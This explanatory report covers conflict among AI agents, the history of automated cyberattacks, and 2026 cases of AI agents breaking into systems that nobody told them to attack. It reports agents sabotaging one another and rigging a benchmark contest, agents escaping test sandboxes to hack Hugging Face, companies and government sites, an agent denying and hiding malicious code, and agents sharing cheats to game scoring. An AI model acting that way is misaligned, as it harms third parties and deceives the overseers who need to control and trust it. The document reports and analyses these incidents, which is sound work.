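Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the scarce resource was control of a program. Three agents running on the same Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same program on a shared server in a different programming language. Only one could succeed, and at first none knew the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

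Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other. They stopped each other's software, locked each other out of the server and disguised their own programs. An agent running on Mythos Preview noted that cutting off the others would be "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but considered doing it anyway to end the struggle.

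Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. In some runs all but one of the agents gave up. With Mythos 5, a much more capable model, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others were following different orders and meant no harm. Many then apologised in notes on the server, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to decide.

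The 98 per cent figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then undid what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner. If the server had controlled a water supply, even a brief lockout could have done real damage before the agent reversed it.

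Several Mythos 5 groups settled the dispute with a contest over which language made the program perform best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' orders. That is a sensible way to end a dispute over a test program, but a government might not accept a concession its software made without asking.

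The three agents in each run were also copies of the same model, so the experiment cannot show whether Mythos 5 would make peace with a model from another company. In a separate test, up to 80 agents built a computer game together. Changes by the older models often clashed and never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Agents cooperated well when they had little to compete for. In one group, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 software flaws and learned to specialise in different kinds.

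### Why the agents clashed

One cause is that copies of a model tend to make the same choice. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents picked an identical name for their part of a shared project. That did little harm, but the same tendency causes problems when capacity is limited. When agents managed jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests, or about one in 20,000. Each agent had to persist because the others did, much as trading programs drove one another on in the flash crash.

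AI agents can still share a resource inefficiently when they have accurate information about it. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment with two servers, one of which had recovered from a failure but was still listed as unavailable in its status report. Nine agents received the same prompt and saw a record of a successful request to the recovered server. That server could handle six jobs and the other could handle two, so the group could have finished eight. In all 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 in which the agents also knew that recovery was possible, all nine chose the recovered server, so only six jobs were finished and the other server stood idle. An agent that expected the other eight to choose the recovered server would have had a 6 in 9 chance of success there and certain success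 at the other server.

All five models tested, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, left some capacity unused after seeing the record. Ezaki and his co-authors report that in two models, giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, spread the requests more evenly. Agents that work for different countries would have different data and orders, and perhaps different models, so they should be less alike to begin with.

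Agents also mistake interference for hostility. On Anthropic's server, no agent set out to harm another, but each found that something kept undoing its work. Any agent that retaliated gave the others good reason to think it was hostile. This resembles Fearon's problem of private information, since no agent knew the others' orders. The problem should be easier to solve between agents than between states, because an agent that says "my user wants this in another language" has little reason to lie.

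The third cause is that agents can pursue a goal too literally. Most orders have unstated limits. Someone who asks an assistant to buy shoes expects it to choose the right size and stay within a reasonable budget. An agent that observes only the stated limits may continue even when its work starts to damage someone else's. The agents that drained the energy reserve had a similar problem, because they had orders to keep their own power on and took little account of the later consequences.

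### Two countries and one aquifer

Such behaviour could affect governments if, for example, two countries let AI managers pump water from the same aquifer, an underground layer of rock that holds water. Suppose the aquifer starts full at 100 units, and each year the water left after pumping grows by 10 per cent, up to that limit. If each manager takes 4.5 units a year, the remaining 91 grow back to 100. Together they can take at most 100 − 100 / 1.1, or about 9.1 units, a year without lowering the level. This growth rule roughly describes fish stocks. Real aquifers do not refill in proportion to the water left, but the two countries would still face the same conflict of interest.

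If each manager has orders to meet its farmers' full demand of 10 units a year, the first year's pumping leaves 80 units, which grow to 88 by the next year. The stock keeps shrinking, and by the seventh year only 7.4 units remain, when the managers need 20 to meet demand. By the time the aquifer is empty, each country has received about 64 units. If each had taken 4.5 a year, it would have passed that total in the fifteenth year and could have continued indefinitely.

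Restraint by one country would not be enough. If one takes 4.5 units a year and the other takes 10, the aquifer runs short in the eleventh year, after the careful country has had 45 units and the other 100. A manager with the aquifer to itself would gain by waiting, because a unit left in the ground becomes 1.1 units the next year. But if another manager will pump half of the water there, the one that waits gets back only 0.55 units. Each could instead promise to hold back only as long as the other does, which works if each can see how much the other pumps.

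AI managers might find such an arrangement on their own. In a simulated market run by Anthropic, agents with no private channel kept prices high by matching one another's public listings. Those agents were colluding against customers, but two water managers could use public pumping records in the same way to settle on 4.5 units each. They would have to judge whether the records had been falsified. In another Anthropic test, agents chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

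The overuse could become a dispute between governments only if it continued for years uncorrected, which is unlikely if officials are paying attention. After two years of heavy pumping, a quarter of the water is gone, and engineers on both sides can measure the level in their own wells. Either government could then order its AI manager to pump less. A dispute becomes more likely if officials have stopped checking, if neither country has another source of water, or if both see the level falling but refuse to cut back first. In the last case, the AI managers would be carrying out their governments' policy, and human managers with the same orders would have caused the same dispute.

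The country that runs short would also have to blame the other government. If it believes the other side's software made a mistake, the two water ministries can agree on new limits. If it believes officials ordered the heavy pumping, it may treat the shortage as a hostile act, as the agents on Anthropic's server did with one another. Even then, past water disputes suggest the result would probably be protests and negotiations. Jordan and Saudi Arabia pumped from the same aquifer for decades, and in 2015 they agreed to end pumping in a protected zone along their border.

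No governments are known to have had a dispute because their AI agents overused a shared resource. The closest real events are much smaller. Willis and colleagues cite AI crawlers, programs that collect training data from the web, which knocked some small code-hosting sites offline by downloading too much at once. Anthropic also modelled its server experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

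Resources that agents can exhaust quickly are more likely to cause trouble than water. An aquifer takes years to run dry, but agents that send requests 30 times a second can overwhelm a computing service or a data link between two countries before any official has looked at the problem. The country that loses the service would see a flood of traffic from abroad, which can look the same as a deliberate cyberattack.

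## Automated cyber operations from worms to AI agents

Software was breaking into computers without human guidance long before AI agents existed. In an automated cyber operation, software chooses and carries out some or all of the steps after launch. Examples include a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and a team of AI agents searching a ministry's files. The two differ in which decisions people leave to the software.

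1. Spreading alone: the software copies itself to whatever computers it can reach.
2. Choosing targets alone: it tells computers apart and decides which of them to attack.
3. Choosing methods alone: it works out how to break in or what to do next, and tries something else when that fails, instead of following steps its makers wrote in advance.
4. Running a whole campaign alone: given a general aim, it picks targets and methods and decides when to move on, without a person approving any step.

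Software can have one of these abilities without those listed before it. An AI agent that gets a single target from its operator may choose all its methods but never spread. The scale also doesn't measure harm. NotPetya, probably the most expensive cyberattack on record, did little autonomously except spread.

### The Morris worm and Stuxnet

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms on 2 November 1988. Morris wanted it to spread quietly, so the worm first checked whether a computer already had a copy. An administrator could have faked the answer to keep the worm out, so Morris had it install itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. This rate was far too high, and copies piled up until the computers were too slow to use. A rough estimate from the time was that the worm reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the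 internet. The US General Accounting Office cited damage estimates ranging from $100,000 to $10 million.

No state was behind the worm, and it had no particular target. A court sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a $10,050 fine. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, paid for a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to future attacks.

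Stuxnet, which a Belarusian security company discovered in June 2010, caused damage only where it found industrial controllers arranged like those at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. At Natanz, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the plant's operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. There is no reliable public figure for the cost.

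The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet by late September 2010, around 60 per cent of them in Iran. Stuxnet was a weapon meant for one plant, but it spread to tens of thousands of computers in other countries, where it did little harm. The oil company Chevron later said it had found Stuxnet in its network but had suffered no damage.

David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012, citing interviews with officials, that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet. Neither government has confirmed it. Iran admitted in November 2010 that malicious software had caused problems with some of its centrifuges. It did not respond with open force, but it expanded its cyber units, and American officials blamed Iran for attacks on American banks that began in 2012.

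Stuxnet selected its targets without human direction, but only by comparing each computer with a detailed description of the Natanz plant that its makers had written. They had little alternative, since the plant's controllers were not connected to the internet and nobody could have steered the attack from outside.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began locking files on Windows computers and demanding a few hundred dollars to unlock them. It used a flaw that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept secret for its own operations until someone published the agency's tools. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. It spread much more slowly after a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that turned out to work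 as an off switch.

English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Cyence, a company that models risks for insurers, estimated worldwide losses at up to $4 billion. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom.

The United States publicly blamed North Korea for the WannaCry worm in December 2017, with support from Britain, Japan and other allies. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer the following year, and the Treasury imposed sanctions. North Korea denied any involvement. If North Korea was responsible, its worm also hit the countries it depended on most, because WannaCry tried internet addresses at random. The victims included Chinese universities and about 1,000 computers at Russia's interior ministry.

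NotPetya was aimed more specifically at Ukraine. On 27 June 2017 it entered Ukrainian companies through an update to a popular tax and accounting program. It then copied itself through company networks, spreading from the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies to their offices around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their data by paying. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the American drug maker Merck initially reported losses of $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Russia's state oil company Rosneft also reported an attack that day.

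In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed the NotPetya attack on the Russian military, which denied responsibility. The United States imposed sanctions the next month and charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020. As with WannaCry, the victims' governments took more than six months to name a culprit publicly and responded with sanctions and criminal charges.

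WannaCry and NotPetya both belong at the bottom of the scale. People chose where NotPetya started, but after that the software did not distinguish a Ukrainian ministry from a Danish port operator. Stuxnet reached about half as many computers as WannaCry but harmed almost nothing outside its target, because its code singled out the system it was built to attack. Letting software choose its targets can therefore limit the damage if its makers know the target as well as Stuxnet's did, though a state that attacks in a hurry probably will not have that knowledge.

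### DARPA's contest and MonsterMind

The worms relied on weaknesses their makers already knew about. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge tested whether software could find new ones. In the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven automated systems each received copies of the same unfamiliar programs. They had to find the flaws, repair their own copies and prove that they could break into their rivals' copies, all without human help. A repair took a program out of service for a while and lost the system points, so each system had to judge whether a flaw was worth fixing.

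The winner, Mayhem, earned a $2 million prize for ForAllSecure, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers. Mayhem then came last in a contest against teams of human hackers. DARPA held its own contest in public and released the programs and records, so it is much better documented than any secret operation. The software in DARPA's contest chose its methods without human help, but only against targets that the organisers supplied, on a simplified operating system that DARPA had made for the purpose.

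The evidence for MonsterMind, an American programme for automatic defence, is far weaker. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described it to the journalist James Bamford for a 2014 Wired article. According to Snowden, MonsterMind would detect attacks on the United States from patterns in internet traffic, block them automatically, and be able to strike back without a person deciding to. Snowden worried that it would hit innocent third countries, because attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers.

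The account of MonsterMind comes from Snowden alone. Nobody has published a document that describes the programme, and the NSA declined to comment. If Snowden is right, the software would have chosen targets on its own, and might have chosen computers in a country that had nothing to do with the original attack. His account doesn't establish that the programme ever struck back at anyone.

### GTG-1002

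Language models made it possible for software to choose its methods against real organisations, whose networks are much messier than those in a contest. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

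A human operator first gave copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a target. The copies then explored the organisation's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, they searched databases and sorted what they found by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second. People approved the move from exploring systems to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of what to steal.

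The size of the human role depends on how it is measured. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes, or about 4 per cent of the total time. But during that review the person decided whether to break in, and that decision matters more for relations between states than the hours of work before it. GTG-1002's software therefore ranks on the scale as choosing its own methods but not its targets.

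Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that the company did not say how it had identified the hackers or who the victims were. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence". Anthropic could see the attackers' accounts and everything they asked Claude to do, so it may have had good grounds, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

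Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that the company gave defenders no technical traces to look for. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. LeCun worked for a competitor, and Anthropic's account could be true even if the company had a selfish reason to publish it. The missing traces are a more serious problem, because without them other researchers could not check Anthropic's account against their own records.

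Others doubted that Claude could have done so much. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, the security researcher Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute has since found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. This result makes Tentler's objection much weaker and Anthropic's account easier to believe, but it does not settle what an older Claude model did in 2025, because Mythos Preview came out in April 2026.

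### The attack on Taiwan's government

In July 2026 a team of AI agents spent about four days breaking into Taiwanese government systems, apparently with less supervision than GTG-1002's operators had given Claude. Dream, an Israeli company that sells cybersecurity to governments, reconstructed the campaign from the attackers' working files. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* (2026) reports that Dream found 1,395 of these files in an online archive. Dream did not name the victim, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan, whose Ministry of Digital Affairs then confirmed an attack.

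The attackers combined two free, open-source agent programs. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes 12 waves of activity with up to eight agents working at once, each on its own target or technique. They mapped 21 connected systems, got into 85 employees' accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then moved on to the government's technology suppliers, at least seven energy companies and Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, which they scanned for weaknesses.

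According to Dream, the agents estimated a plan's chance of success before they tried it. Between waves, they read published security research for ideas that suited the target, and they changed their approach without a person directing the next move. They also discarded seven false findings, one of which was an email server that had timed out. GTG-1002's operators had to do that kind of checking themselves. However, the attackers' files would show only the errors the system noticed, so seven is the minimum number of false findings.

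Taiwan's ministry described the operation differently, saying that the hackers combined manual work with help from AI agents (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026). Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, said that a capable human operator must have chosen the victim and set the objective. Dream declined to give Reuters its data, so outsiders have been unable to compare the two accounts. Both might be right if people prepared the attack and the agents ran most of it.

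The evidence for a state's involvement is slight. The ministry said the attack came from overseas but did not say from where. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that internal messages were in simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, rather than the traditional characters used in Taiwan. That suggests an operator from the mainland, but not necessarily one who works for its government. This evidence is weaker than it would have been ten years ago, because anyone can now tell a language model to write its notes in simplified Chinese. The choice of victims fits a spy agency, because criminals would usually look for something easier to sell than a nuclear regulator's weak points.

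### exploit_agent

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reported a system called "exploit_agent" that could begin an attack without human approval. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system as several AI agents that watch widely used web software for security fixes. When a fix appears, the agents infer which flaw it repairs, write code to exploit the flaw and use that code on their own. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

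This automates every step from finding a weakness to breaking in. Google also found scripts for use after a break-in, including one that removed rival attackers' tools. Choosing a whole country's media and schools as targets still looks like a human decision. On the scale, then, exploit_agent chose its methods alone, and perhaps also individual victims within a group its operators had set. The public accounts do not establish that it ran a whole campaign.

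Google gave no error rate for exploit_agent but said that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. Other evidence suggests that many automated attacks fail. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

Google did not name a group or a state. It found comments in Russian in the system's code, but many Russian speakers have no connection with the Russian government, and attackers can plant such clues. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their software resemble North Korea's, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. French media companies could interest a government, but a script that removes rival hackers' access is at least as typical of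 criminals who want sole control of a victim's systems.

Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described Google's discovery more cautiously in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). He said the system could go from a published fix to an "attempted break-in" without a person steering each step. He also thought that well-funded states kept an advantage in long operations against a chosen target. In such operations, an early, noisy mistake can waste months of preparation, whereas a criminal who attacks thousands of websites can tolerate failing at most of them.

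States are nevertheless building similar tools. According to Otto, Google found a group linked to China developing an automated attack system, probably for espionage. Google also saw attackers use free attack software against an American aerospace organisation.

### Which operation was the first of its kind

None of these three operations was literally the first attack that software carried out largely or entirely on its own, though people described each one that way. The Morris worm needed nobody after its release, and WannaCry locked files in about 150 countries without anyone approving a step. The worms were more independent of their makers than Claude was of GTG-1002's operators, but they could only follow the steps their makers had written.

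Anthropic called GTG-1002 the first documented attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". That is true if it means the software chose its own methods against real targets, which neither the worms nor DARPA's contestants did. GTG-1002 remains the earliest publicly reported operation of that kind that a company has blamed on a state.

*Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN report, says that Kenny Huang, the head of Taiwan's network information centre, called the July attack the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's ministry, however, described the attack as hybrid, which seems inconsistent with "fully automated". AI agents had also helped hackers break into government systems before. GTG-1002 had targeted government agencies in 2025, and Trend Micro, a security company, found that another group had used an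 AI agent to compromise six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The agents in Taiwan may have been the first to extend an attack on a government to new targets by themselves, but this depends on Dream's reading of files that outsiders have not seen.

Google's claim about exploit_agent is the easiest to defend because Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee stated it narrowly. She told Information Age that this was the first case Google had identified of attackers using language models to automate finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to break in. Headlines about the first fully automated AI cyberattack left out most of those conditions. They also left out that an OpenAI agent had hacked the development platform Hugging Face that summer without anyone ordering it to.

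No publicly known state operation has clearly reached the top of the scale. The Taiwan campaign comes closest, if a state was behind it. Automated operations have still changed considerably since 2017, because an attacker no longer needs to know in advance how to get into a particular network.

### Attack and defence in 2026

Attackers and defenders both use AI to find software flaws. The most dangerous are zero-days, which attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. According to Otto, Google counted an average of eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026, and 22 in August.

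The jump in August could be a fluke, and investigators with better tools may be catching attacks they would once have missed. But Google's researchers had already reported in May that attackers had probably used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. John Hultquist, their chief analyst, said in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) that for each such case they could trace, there were "probably many more out there".

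AI has also made attacks faster and cheaper. In August 2026 attackers used language models to build lists of targets and break into hundreds of organisations that ran PaperCut, Australian print-management software. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who used a coding chatbot and instructions for AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours. Dream argued after the Taiwan attack that the cost of a competent attack had collapsed, without a similar fall in the cost of defence.

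Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, the company held the model back because it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. In June, Anthropic extended access to another 150 organisations in 15 countries.

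A published fix protects only those who have installed it, and exploit_agent turns each fix into instructions for attacking those who have not. In 2017, organisations had two months to install the fix that would have stopped WannaCry, and many failed to. Now some may have only days. A hospital cannot always restart its systems at short notice, and a power company may have to test a change for weeks before making it.

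Defenders still have some advantages. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SecureWorld that the agents in Taiwan relied on familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords, which the agencies could have fixed beforehand. In the British tests, Mythos Preview struggled to get into a well-protected network that people were actively defending. Software makers can also run the same AI on their programs before release, when a repair costs little and reveals nothing to attackers. This may eventually favour defenders of new software, but governments and utilities will run old software for many years.

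So far, AI has probably helped attackers more than it has helped slow or poorly funded defenders, while organisations that can fix their systems within days have been put at much less of a disadvantage. Among attackers, it seems to have helped small groups more than states, which could already afford skilled hackers. A break-in at a foreign ministry is therefore weaker evidence of another government's involvement than it was when few groups other than governments could have carried one out.

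## Break-ins by AI agents that nobody ordered

Some of the break-ins in 2026 were uninstructed intrusions, which AI agents carried out without any person telling them to. Companies and governments disclosed a series of these. Most happened during tests in which people had asked an agent to hack a practice target and it attacked a real one instead.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. ExploitGym, the benchmark it used, tests whether agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. As OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July, the agents should have had no open internet access, but they got online. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and they broke in to look for them.

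A later technical report by OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator control of one of Hugging Face's computing clusters. They also used other people's accounts on four other services. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The harm was modest for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but it found no sign of tampering with its public models and data (Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*).

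Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and alerted the FBI. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that nobody knew at that point that the intruder was an AI agent rather than a human hacker or a foreign adversary. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In May, its agents began leaving notes for one another on an improvised message board inside the company's research systems. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet the next day.

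Both companies are based in the United States, so the break-in did not set one government against another. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, responded by urging care in the use of AI agents (GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, 2026). By then an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, but the government did not know it yet.

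### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional network, and told them that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. The models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

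Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. It obtained passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials collected there to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

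An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but three accidents are too few to show a trend.

The earliest of these break-ins took place in April, so Anthropic missed some of them for about three months. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not name any of the three. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of the break-ins crossed a national border, or which government should have responded.

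### The British government's tests

A state was running the agents in the tests at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI asked them to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network and gave them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* confirms press reports that agents acted without authorisation in 10 of 122 test runs. In those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

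In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to look harmless, according to Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*. The maintainer rejected the code.

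The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and shut the tests down within about an hour. AISI found no harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It informed GitHub, the American platform that hosted the project, and promised live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. If the maintainer had approved the code, investigators in other countries might have traced an attack on public software to a British government agency.

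The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether such disclosures were a stunt to show off the power of the companies' models. That explanation does not fit AISI's account well, because AISI sells no models and the episode embarrassed it.

Agents have also broken into systems outside tests. In a case that became public in August, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the assistant hacked the gym's booking system (Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, 2026).

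### Medicare statistics in Australia

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's research team had an internal model look up public spending on medicines. The agent tried a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the site repeatedly blocked the agent. The agent found a way around the blocks, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server.

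The Australian government did not find out for 84 days. OpenAI told the government on 10 September in an email to a public mailbox. Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, passed the message to the government's cyber security centre five days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese heard about it the following weekend and made it public on 24 September.

The damage seems to have been slight. Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, said the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Marles calls the impact "relatively minor" but the delay in reporting it "utterly unacceptable". Compton's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patient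 records.

Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set up a task force to find out whether anyone had broken the law. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised its own task force in Australia. By then the government had begun moving sensitive Medicare data to new systems, and observers expected it to make companies report rogue agents, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government wanted to bring criminal charges if it could, but had not yet determined who was legally responsible.

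The Australian government therefore treated the break-in as a company's failure. Albanese directed his anger at OpenAI and used the case to argue for Australian rules on AI.

### American and Canadian government websites

Outsiders discovered some of the other cases. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents had been trading answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki. Researchers believe the agents were OpenAI's (Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). Within days, independent researchers had identified at least 12 more websites that the agents had reached, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). The wiki case shows that a company can lose track of what its agents do online, although leaving messages on an open wiki is not a break-in.

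In early October, researchers described attempts by AI agents to hack government websites in the United States and Canada. The agents were apparently trying to collect datasets, and they failed. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) reports that the evidence points to agents from Google and OpenAI, but the researchers could not say with confidence who was responsible. In the other cases, the operator of the agents eventually came forward. When no operator does, the victim has only its own records, which may not show whose agent it was or what instructions it had.

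### Why the agents broke in

OpenAI and Anthropic both put much of the blame on operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. An agent that can do its task has little reason to look for the answer elsewhere, and there is good evidence that impossible tasks played a part. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

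Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute also emphasises the choices of the people who ran the tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Stokel-Walker's article *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Her description fits Anthropic's cases best, because the company had told its models to attack and had misinformed them about where they were. Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values.

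But a badly built test cannot fully explain the break-ins. Nobody asked the agent that looked up Australian medicine spending or the gym-goer's assistant to hack anything. AISI found that some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe they had to go beyond the challenge's intended scope to solve it, but agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

These agents all kept going when the permitted route failed, and they may have learned to do so in training. AI companies train agents by setting them tasks and rewarding success, which strengthens the behaviour that led to it. If an agent cheats and the grading software does not detect it, training strengthens the cheating. In one example OpenAI found, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. In another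 task, a post on a practice website had to show a certain time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer running the site and changed the time there.

OpenAI reports that this kind of probing became more common over part of the research model's training. That supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the model was also changing in other ways. A better test would be to train the same model again without rewarding cheating and see whether it still broke into other systems. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that models from several developers behave this way. He told Stokel-Walker that the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it and still cannot.

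Agents also copied one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI to investigate. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary of the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers. Within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it.

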